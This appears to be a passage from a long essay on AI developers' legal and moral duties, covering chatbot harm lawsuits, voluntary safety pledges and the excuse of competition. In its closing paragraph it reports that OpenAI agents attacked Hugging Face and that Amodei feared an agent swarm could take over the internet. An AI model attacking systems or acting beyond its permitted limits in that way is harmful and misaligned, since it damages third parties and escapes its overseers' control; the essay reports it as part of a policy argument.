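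Kierans and colleagues, who wrote before Ramakrishnan's article appeared, argue that careful records reduce a company's liability. They rely on research in the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good documentation of safety practices can help a company defend itself and get insurance. This is plausible for a developer that finds a danger and fixes it, but records don't help one that finds a danger and releases the model anyway. A developer can't know before it runs a test which of these it will be.

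Strict liability removes part of the problem, since a developer that must pay whether or not it was careful gains nothing by claiming ignorance. It would also have a reason to look for dangers, so that it could avoid paying for them. But test results could still help victims prove that the model caused their injuries. Under Weil's scheme, the results could also increase punitive damages by showing that a small accident had nearly been a catastrophe.

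Lawmakers could also forbid victims to use a developer's safety tests as evidence. American federal courts apply a similar rule to repairs. If a landlord mends a broken step after someone falls, the injured person cannot use the repair to prove that the landlord was negligent, because otherwise landlords might leave steps broken. Extending the rule to AI tests would encourage testing, but it could deprive victims of their best evidence.

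Ramakrishnan's solution is to have government bodies or neutral experts ensure that developers investigate risks before release. That seems right, because a developer that must run a test cannot protect itself by skipping it. His objection therefore supports adding regulation to liability, and he does not think courts should stop hearing negligence claims.

### What courts have decided so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The ruling meant only that the case could continue, assuming Garcia's allegations were true, though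 George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes a journalist who called it AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and four others, so no jury decided whether the companies were at fault.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine are suing for negligence and strict product liability, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it blames any harm partly or wholly on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The claim that such use was unforeseeable is weak, since so many people use ChatGPT that some were bound to discuss suicide with it. Causation may be the better defence, because the parents must show that their son would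 probably have lived if the chatbot had responded differently.

In February 2026, the Superior Court ordered that *Raine* and similar suits proceed together in San Francisco (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order covers twelve cases, according to the National Law Review, some of which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. It did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. The joint proceeding was still open in October, when the Wan case joined it.

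One of the twelve cases is about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause that suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge ruled on procedural grounds, because the state proceedings would not resolve all the federal claims.

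Claims by people who never used the chatbot are a better guide to what developers owe the public. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and victims and their families say that ChatGPT helped him. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. It also argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them in late November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

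OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the shooter's account in June 2025, after it was flagged for concerning behaviour, but did not tell the police. The provincial government sued OpenAI in California in September. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy".

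The burden, in Hand's terms, is larger than the negligible effort of one call, because a company that reported every alarming conversation would expose many harmless people to police visits. The province also has to show that OpenAI had a duty to call. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court required psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, but a chatbot company is not a therapist and may not know who is in danger. The case also illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry, because OpenAI's monitoring gave the province much of its argument, while a company that never checked its users' conversations would have had no warning to ignore.

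The suit is pending, and whether it continues depends partly on the next government. The government that filed it has since lost an election, and CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that the departing attorney general asked the incoming premier to confirm that he would continue it.

These cases show that claims against developers can get past the first stage, but they have not yet settled what reasonable care requires. The law may develop slowly, because companies settle most strong claims before judgment. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users. That verdict suggests that juries will hold companies responsible for how they design software, though the case was about social media, not AI.

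### Victims in another country

If the Kenyan patient sues in Kenya, the court must also decide whether it has authority over an American company that may have no office there. If she wins, she may have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, because the company keeps its money in the United States. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's liability judgments.

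She could sue in California instead, as other foreigners have done. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes one such case, filed in San Francisco in October. Suing there would bring her closer to the company's money and records, but she would need an American lawyer. The court may also apply the law of the country where the injury happened, or decide that another country is a better place for the trial. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province has had to argue that its suit should stay in the United States because the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are there.

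Getting evidence from abroad is difficult even for a government. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging that order in court. A single patient in Nairobi would be much less likely to get the developer's test results.

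Several companies in different countries may also have contributed to the harm. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can deal with the local firm, but it is unclear what the American developer owes. The local firm may be unable to afford compensation, while the developer that could afford it is beyond the court's reach.

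The European Union has made some claims easier for people injured there, though this does not help the Kenyan patient. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that a product was defective.

In a disaster that hit many countries, victims would also compete for the same money. If hospitals lost $5 billion in each of ten countries and the developer had $30 billion, an equal division would pay everyone 60% of their losses. But no rule guarantees an equal division, and American victims, who can sue at home, might collect first. The nuclear treaties deal with this by sending all claims from an accident to the courts of one country, normally the one where it happened, and forbidding those courts to discriminate by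 nationality. An AI disaster may not have a single location, so a similar treaty would have to name a court or create a common compensation fund. Tran considers such funds but doubts that countries racing one another to build AI will readily agree on one.

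## Public safety commitments as promises

British Columbia has to show that OpenAI had a duty to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The province would have a simpler complaint if OpenAI had promised it beforehand to report users who seemed dangerous. OpenAI would then have owed the province that call because of the promise, whether or not reasonable care required one. Developers have made several promises about safety since 2023, often to governments. It is less clear whether these voluntary commitments gave them any new duties.

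A promise doesn't always create a new obligation. A developer that promises not to attack hospitals already owed that to the patients. A promise to let outside inspectors work in its offices probably does create one, since the developer could have taken reasonable care in other ways. Developers can also state plans without promising anything. A developer that says it plans to publish its test results next month is free to change its mind, although it should warn anyone it knows is counting on the results. It gives up that freedom if it commits to publishing them.

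### Why promises bind

T. M. Scanlon thinks promises bind because of the assurance they give. He proposes Principle F in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suppose a developer deliberately leads a health ministry to expect that it will call within a day of any dangerous finding. The developer knows that the ministry wants this assurance and intends to provide it. The ministry understands this, and each side knows that the other understands. Under Principle F, the developer must then make the call unless the ministry agrees otherwise or the developer has some special justification.

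The ministry wanted the matter settled, so it can complain about a broken promise even if it lost nothing by relying on it. But promises like this invite reliance. A ministry that expects the developer to call may decide not to pay for its own monitoring, and if the developer then fails to call, the ministry is worse off than if the developer had said nothing.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace (2003) object that this explanation may be circular. The ministry can be sure of the call only if it thinks the developer has a reason to make it. If that reason is the duty to keep promises, the duty has to exist before the assurance that is supposed to create it. This is less of a problem for promises made by companies than for promises between friends. A developer that breaks its word may lose customers or provoke new regulation, and the ministry can count on the developer's motive to avoid these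 outcomes before anyone decides whether the developer has a duty.

A distrustful ministry is a harder case for Scanlon. If the ministry has heard many such promises and no longer believes them, the developer has not assured it of anything, and Principle F does not seem to apply. A company with a long record of broken promises could then promise whatever it liked and owe nothing, which can't be right.

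Seana Shiffrin (2008) argues instead that a promise transfers a right. Before promising to call the ministry, the developer was free to decide whether to call. The promise gives that decision to the ministry, which may insist on the call or waive it. In Hohfeld's terms, the developer gives up its privilege of not calling, and the ministry gains a claim to the call and the power to waive that claim. The ministry has this claim even if it expects the developer to break the promise, just as someone can own a bicycle that she expects a thief to steal.

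The transfer view has trouble explaining promises to do what one must do anyway. Nobody can transfer a right she doesn't have, and the developer never had a right to endanger patients recklessly. Scanlon can say that a promise not to do so still has a point, because it may assure patients who were unsure before. The transfer view works better for a promise to publish a document by a certain date, because the developer was free not to publish it.

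### Who may insist and who may release

The public cannot accept a promise or release anyone from one without someone to act for it. H. L. A. Hart (1955) described a man who promises his friend that he will look after the friend's elderly mother. The mother benefits, but Hart thought that only the friend had a right to the man's help and could release him from the promise. When a developer makes a safety pledge to a government, the government is in the friend's position and the public is in the mother's. On the transfer view, the government may demand that the company keep its pledge or release the company from it, while the public has only the claims it had before.

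But a government accepts such a promise on the public's behalf. If officials released a developer from its testing pledge in return for campaign donations, they would be giving away a claim that belongs to the public.

On Scanlon's view, the company may also owe it to people who heard the pledge, and whom it meant to reassure, to keep its word. A hospital director who put off buying monitoring software because of the pledge could demand that the company keep its word. The patient in Kenya who has never heard of the company could not make that demand, although she may have more to lose. Scanlon's view also makes it very difficult for the company to be released from the pledge. If everyone to whom it gave the assurance had to consent, one hospital director could hold the company to an outdated test that all the others wanted it to replace.

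Valentini's advice to separate the power to demand that a promise be kept from the power to waive it is useful here. Anyone the company said it would protect, including people who never heard the pledge, should be able to demand that it keep its word. The company has little ground to object if it won trust by promising to protect them. A body that represents these people and acts openly for their benefit should decide whether to release the company from its pledge.

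A pledge to several governments may be one promise to all of them or a separate promise to each. If it is one promise, the governments have to release the company together. If each government received its own promise, Britain could waive its claim without affecting France's. Either way, the American government could not release an American company from a promise to France.

### What companies have promised

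These are the main pledges that companies have made together or matched since 2023:

| Pledge | Who received it | Main content | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | The US government | Test models before release, protect their weights, share information about risks, report capabilities and limitations | Lasts until regulations cover the same issues |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments | Publish safety frameworks, and stop work on a model if its risks stay too high | Companies define "too high", with outside advice |
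| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | The public, with nobody accepting on its behalf | Give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have | None stated |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | President Trump, and arguably customers and the public | Four layers of controls and audits | No deadline |
| Paris, November 2026 | The governments that signed it | Disclose known risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down | Evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |

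Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the scope changed between July and September. The July version covered models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". If that frontier moves with every release, the July version didn't cover a new model that was slightly less powerful than a rival's. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

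Mondaq's *Private Sector Helps Lead The Way* lists twenty governments that the Biden administration consulted about these commitments, including Kenya's. Being consulted did not make Kenya a recipient of the promise, but it may have led Kenyan officials to count on the promise. On Scanlon's view, they could have a complaint if the companies meant to reassure them.

The Seoul pledge was more demanding. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks, in which a developer explains which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. According to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in those frameworks.

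The embedded-evaluator pledges came from two chief executives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team from an outside body such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI "will do the same". This reply is a promise because Altman was answering a specific proposal and said that OpenAI would carry it out.

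Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it is not legally binding, has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. Although Trump also signed, the companies made all the safety commitments, so he is better seen as the promise's recipient.

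In the Paris declaration, governments and companies made promises to each other. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The developers promised to have ways to shut down models within their control, even during training. The governments promised, among other things, to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. If France failed to set up such a channel, OpenAI would have a complaint against France, but OpenAI would still owe the other governments a way to shut down its models. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when the declaration came out, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

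### Scoring the 2023 commitments

At a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES), Wang and colleagues presented the most thorough check of whether companies kept their promises. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

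The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of them scored zero and none met all three indicators. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the company scores it reports average 17%.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is somewhat inflated because companies that made no sound or image models passed automatically.

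The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, and just one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. A zero may therefore mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it, so the scores don't show that the companies broke 47% of their promises. Non-disclosure is most excusable for weight security, since a detailed account of the security measures could help someone steal the weights. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

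The scores may also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. A company that met an indicator might also have done the same thing without making a promise.

The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies publish evidence, for example in a report six months later. Embedded evaluators could also check security measures that a company can't safely describe in public. But outsiders would still depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

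### How a promise can acquire legal force

An American court usually enforces a promise only if the other side gave something in return. It can make an exception when someone reasonably relied on the promise and would otherwise suffer an injustice. The hospital director who put off buying software could try that argument, but a patient who had never heard of the pledge could not.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, may be able to act where individuals can't. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023), a lawyer at the firm Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could treat a broken safety pledge as deception. According to the article, the FTC has already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. The FTC looks at the "net impression" a statement makes on a reasonable consumer,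 so fine print doesn't necessarily protect a company. When executives promised at the White House to test their models for dangers, they gave a fairly clear impression that they would do so.

The case for deception is strongest when a company says it is keeping a pledge that it has secretly dropped. Deception is harder to show if the company made the pledge sincerely and later abandoned it openly. The statement must also matter to consumers' choices, and few people choose a chatbot based on how well its developer protects the model's weights. Most of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements, so courts have seldom tested how far its power over such promises extends. For a first offence, the FTC usually gets an order to stop, and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order.

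The FTC would have difficulty enforcing the White House Accord. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports the Accord and argues that the FTC could punish companies that break it. But it also raises the questions of who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust" and whether a good audit would protect the company from a lawsuit. A new company that never signed the Accord would have made no promise for the FTC to enforce.

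The FTC also has to choose to act. DiResta, in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that the Trump administration told the agency to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC has since set aside an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, while continuing to pursue companies for deceptive claims about AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation concerns how they disclosed and contained incidents with AI agents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, so it may not settle whether a pledge made at the White House is enforceable. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan,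 who chaired the FTC when companies made the 2023 commitments, as calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". She wants Congress to regulate AI.

A company can also make its promise to an official who has legal power over it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to that October, after OpenAI made a series of commitments.

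The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee may halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general of major changes to how it is governed.

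These undertakings are much firmer than the White House pledges, because OpenAI wrote the directors' duties into the company's charter and the officials can go to court. But the undertakings do not give the public a claim. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the people its public purpose is meant to benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the duty to weigh that purpose against profit, so the hospital patients, like Hart's elderly mother, stand to benefit but have no claim of their own. The strength of the undertakings also depends heavily on whether the safety committee is willing to stop a profitable release, especially since the nonprofit and the company began with nearly the same directors.

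Some statutes now also require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which turns part of a voluntary pledge into a legal duty.

### Vague words and conditions

Critics often point to the wording of these pledges. AI Central notes that the 308-word White House Accord uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the Paris declaration is too weak.

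A vague promise can still be broken. People may disagree about whether a company's controls are "robust", but a company with no controls at all has clearly failed to keep the Accord. The word "should" gives companies little excuse either. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the signed text as saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. Without a deadline, a company must act within a reasonable time, and several years would be hard to call reasonable when new models appear every few months.

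How much a vague promise requires depends partly on why promises bind. If a promise transfers a right, the company gives up only what its words clearly transfer. On Scanlon's view, promises bind because of the assurance they give, so the company owes what it knowingly led people to expect. Scanlon's view is more convincing here, because a company that accepts praise for promising independent audits shouldn't be able to say later that it meant an audit by a relative of its founder.

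A promise can also have conditions and still create a real duty. A developer that promises to call "if we find a break-in ability" must call as soon as it finds one, while a promise to call "if we feel like it" obliges it to do nothing. The Paris wording on evaluation falls between these. A developer could probably refuse outside evaluators for a minor update, but not for the most dangerous model it had ever built, because evaluation would then be appropriate on any honest reading.

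A condition in a safety promise is least trustworthy when the company controls whether it applies. Suppose a developer's safety framework rules out releasing any model that succeeds in more than 20% of simulated hospital break-ins. A new model succeeds in 35%, and the company raises the limit to 40% the same afternoon. It has followed the new framework but broken its promise, because people accepted the old limit as a constraint on this kind of decision. The company may revise a limit it has good reason to think is wrong, but it should do so openly and before it has a model waiting for release.

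### When a company may withdraw

A developer may stop keeping a promise when someone entitled to release the developer from it does so, or when the promise ends on its own terms. The 2023 commitments were to last only until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so a weak law on testing might end a stronger promise to test. The signatories of the 2026 Accord avoided this by committing themselves regardless of later legislation. A change of government does not release developers from their promises either. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' commitments remained after a later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

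A promise also stops binding a company when keeping it would be seriously wrong, as with the pledge to publish the break-in tests in full. Inconvenience and lost profit don't justify breaking a promise, since nobody could rely on one that could be broken for those reasons. A company that is justified in withdrawing a promise should still tell the people relying on it early enough for them to protect themselves, explain its reasons, and do as much of what it promised as it can. For example, a developer that can't publish its results in full could show them to the hospitals in confidence.

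Many pledges are open-ended policies on a company's own website, and nobody in particular can release the company from them. It is unreasonable to hold a developer forever to a policy it wrote for much weaker models. If it said from the start that it might revise the policy, it may do so for future models after giving notice, though the revision may still be a bad one. According to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

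A developer that will keep a promise only if its rivals do the same can say so when it makes the promise, so that everyone knows how far to rely on it. Amodei called on governments to require other companies to admit embedded evaluators, but he did not make Anthropic's own pledge conditional on other companies doing so, so a rival's refusal would not release Anthropic from its pledge.

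## Whether competition excuses a developer

Amodei pledged to admit evaluators whatever his rivals did, but developers have been less willing to promise to stop work on a dangerous model while their rivals continue, because they think stopping alone would protect nobody. The strongest version of this excuse is in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

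The excuse of competition contains three claims: the harm would happen anyway, a careful company lowers the total risk by continuing to compete, and a duty that only one company keeps burdens that company too much. A developer can't consistently make the first two, because if the harm will happen whatever it does, its own care can't make the harm less likely.

### "Someone else would do it"

Suppose a hired killer knows that if he refuses a job, the client will hire someone else the same day. If he takes the job, he still wrongs the person he kills. She has a claim against everyone that they not kill her, and another killer's willingness to do it doesn't cancel her claim against him. If it did, then with two willing killers, the willingness of each would excuse the other, and she would have no complaint against either.

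On List's account, a contribution can count toward responsibility even when it made no difference to the outcome, so a company can't excuse releasing the break-in model by pointing out that four others would have released it.

Häggström thinks the leading companies carry on partly because they believe someone else would do it if they didn't, and quotes Altman's remark from 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". But he adds that this explanation doesn't automatically excuse them. He compares the companies to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did.

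Even if a rival would eventually build the same model, it would seldom do so at the same time. If the rival needs six months to match a model that can break into hospital computers, hospitals have those six months to repair their software, unless the developer releases its model now.

What someone else would do does seem to matter in some cases. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George is against such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams doubted that this settled whether George should take the job, since he would be doing something he deeply objects to. Still, the people the weapons might kill have some reason to hope he takes it.

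In an easier case, a tired passenger who has never driven a bus takes the wheel from a drunk driver. She puts pedestrians at risk, but each of them is safer than before and would want her to do it. George and the passenger both replace someone worse, whereas a careful developer starts a second bus and races the reckless one. Whether the pedestrians are safer depends on how likely the careful driver is to win and how much faster the race makes both of them drive.

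### A careful company in the race

Suppose a catastrophe is 10% likely if a reckless company leads the race and 5% likely if a careful one does. If the careful company joins, it has a 40% chance of leading, so joining lowers the total risk from 10% to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%. But if joining also makes everyone hurry, and this adds three percentage points to both figures, the total risk is 0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 8% = 11%. The careful company has then made a catastrophe more likely than if it had stayed out.

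| The careful company | Risk if the reckless company leads | Risk if the careful company leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 10% | – | 10% |
| Joins, and nobody speeds up | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Joins, and everybody speeds up | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Joins, everybody speeds up, and the rival copies some of its safeguards | 9% | 8% | 8.6% |

If joining has no effect on speed, it lowers the risk by two points, so a speed-up that adds more than two points outweighs the benefit. The last row assumes that the careful company's example lowers its rival's risk by four points.

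Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on this last effect, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Some public evidence also supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Nobody has measured how much safer the frameworks made those companies' models.

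Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. The industry's history supports the worry about racing, since each new company could see itself as the careful one while adding to the competition. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI.

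A company that wants to race is also a poor judge of these numbers. Saunders warns developers not to "race your own shadow", by which he means hurrying because a race seems close without checking whether it is. A competitor just behind the leader may have caught up by copying it, in which case it may be unable to overtake. He is also unsure how much more responsible some Western companies are than others. If the careful company's true figure were 8% instead of 5%, joining would save only 0.8 points even if nobody sped up.

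Even when joining the race lowers the risk, pausing during it may lower the risk further. Suppose the careful company is already racing, nobody has sped up, and a pause would cut the risk if it leads from 5% to 4%, while the risk if a rival leads stays at 10%. If the pause reduced the company's chance of leading from 40% to 35%, the total risk would fall slightly, from 8% to 7.9%. If its chance fell to 30%, the total would rise to 8.2%. So the argument for joining the race doesn't show that a company should never pause, and a short pause is easier to justify than a long one.

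### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its framework as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could at first loosen these restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but from 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

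Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to delaying work in two situations, both of which involve models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
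- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every company with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation people most fear. A July 2026 revision kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

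Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. For example, its models did well on quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. A report by RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

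Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy put enormous pressure on staff to find that a model was below the next threshold, since finding otherwise could have forced Anthropic to pause. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't think staff made unreasonable decisions. He also doubts that a lone pause would alarm anybody into acting. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

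Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change to weaken their own policies. They became more positive because they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. Anthropic also agreed to publish regular reports on its models' risks, although it still largely judges its own work.

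Karnofsky is right that a company is less likely to admit a danger if doing so will badly hurt the company. But that is just as much a reason to let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. An airline that grounds planes when they fail inspection also has a motive to pass them, and the usual remedy is an independent inspector.

The cost of pausing is a weaker excuse than it looks, because cost limits people's duty to help strangers more than it limits their duty not to endanger them. A ferry company may not leave out lifeboats just because its competitors do and carrying them would make its fares too high. If it can't afford to sail safely, it should stop sailing. Anthropic would answer that when a careful developer leaves, the public is left with less careful ones. That may be true, but it repeats the argument about total risk and depends on the same uncertain numbers.

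Amodei, too, accepts the excuse only up to a point. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Its rivals might well carry on even then.

### The duty to help everyone stop

A developer that says it would stop if the others did has a reason to help make that happen. It should seek rules that bind its competitors as well as itself, not lobby against them, and help build ways to check that everyone follows them, because otherwise it helps create the competition it uses as an excuse.

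Saunders, who used to work at OpenAI, suggests further tests of whether a company is sincere. It should write down in advance the conditions under which it would leave the race, such as a large enough lead, and have a plan for leaving. It could stay open after leaving, with staff making existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones. It should also seriously try to negotiate, even if it expects to fail, because negotiating takes few resources compared with racing.

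Anthropic accepts much of this in principle. Its policy says that outside bodies should probably decide which developers have to show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Saunders criticises the company for persuading California's legislators to remove a proposed public body, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The division might have given the state its own experts on frontier models, though it could not have fined anyone. Anthropic said the division's mandate was too vague, and later said the burden imposed by the amended bill was feasible. Saunders thinks OpenAI behaved much worse, because it warned of the bill's consequences without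 proposing improvements. It also said the matter should be left to the federal government, where no similar law was under way.

In June 2025, Amodei opposed a plan to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He asked for a federal rule requiring developers to disclose how they test their models. But in September 2026, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked, and critics objected that it would override too much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model, and that Anthropic would revise the parts on state law. thezvi answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the proposed federal standard was too weak to justify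 overriding the states.

A company can oppose a badly written bill without breaching this duty, but it should then propose an alternative that would bind it and its rivals at least as firmly. Anthropic has tried to do this.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. He was alarmed that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. No one was hurt in the attack, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

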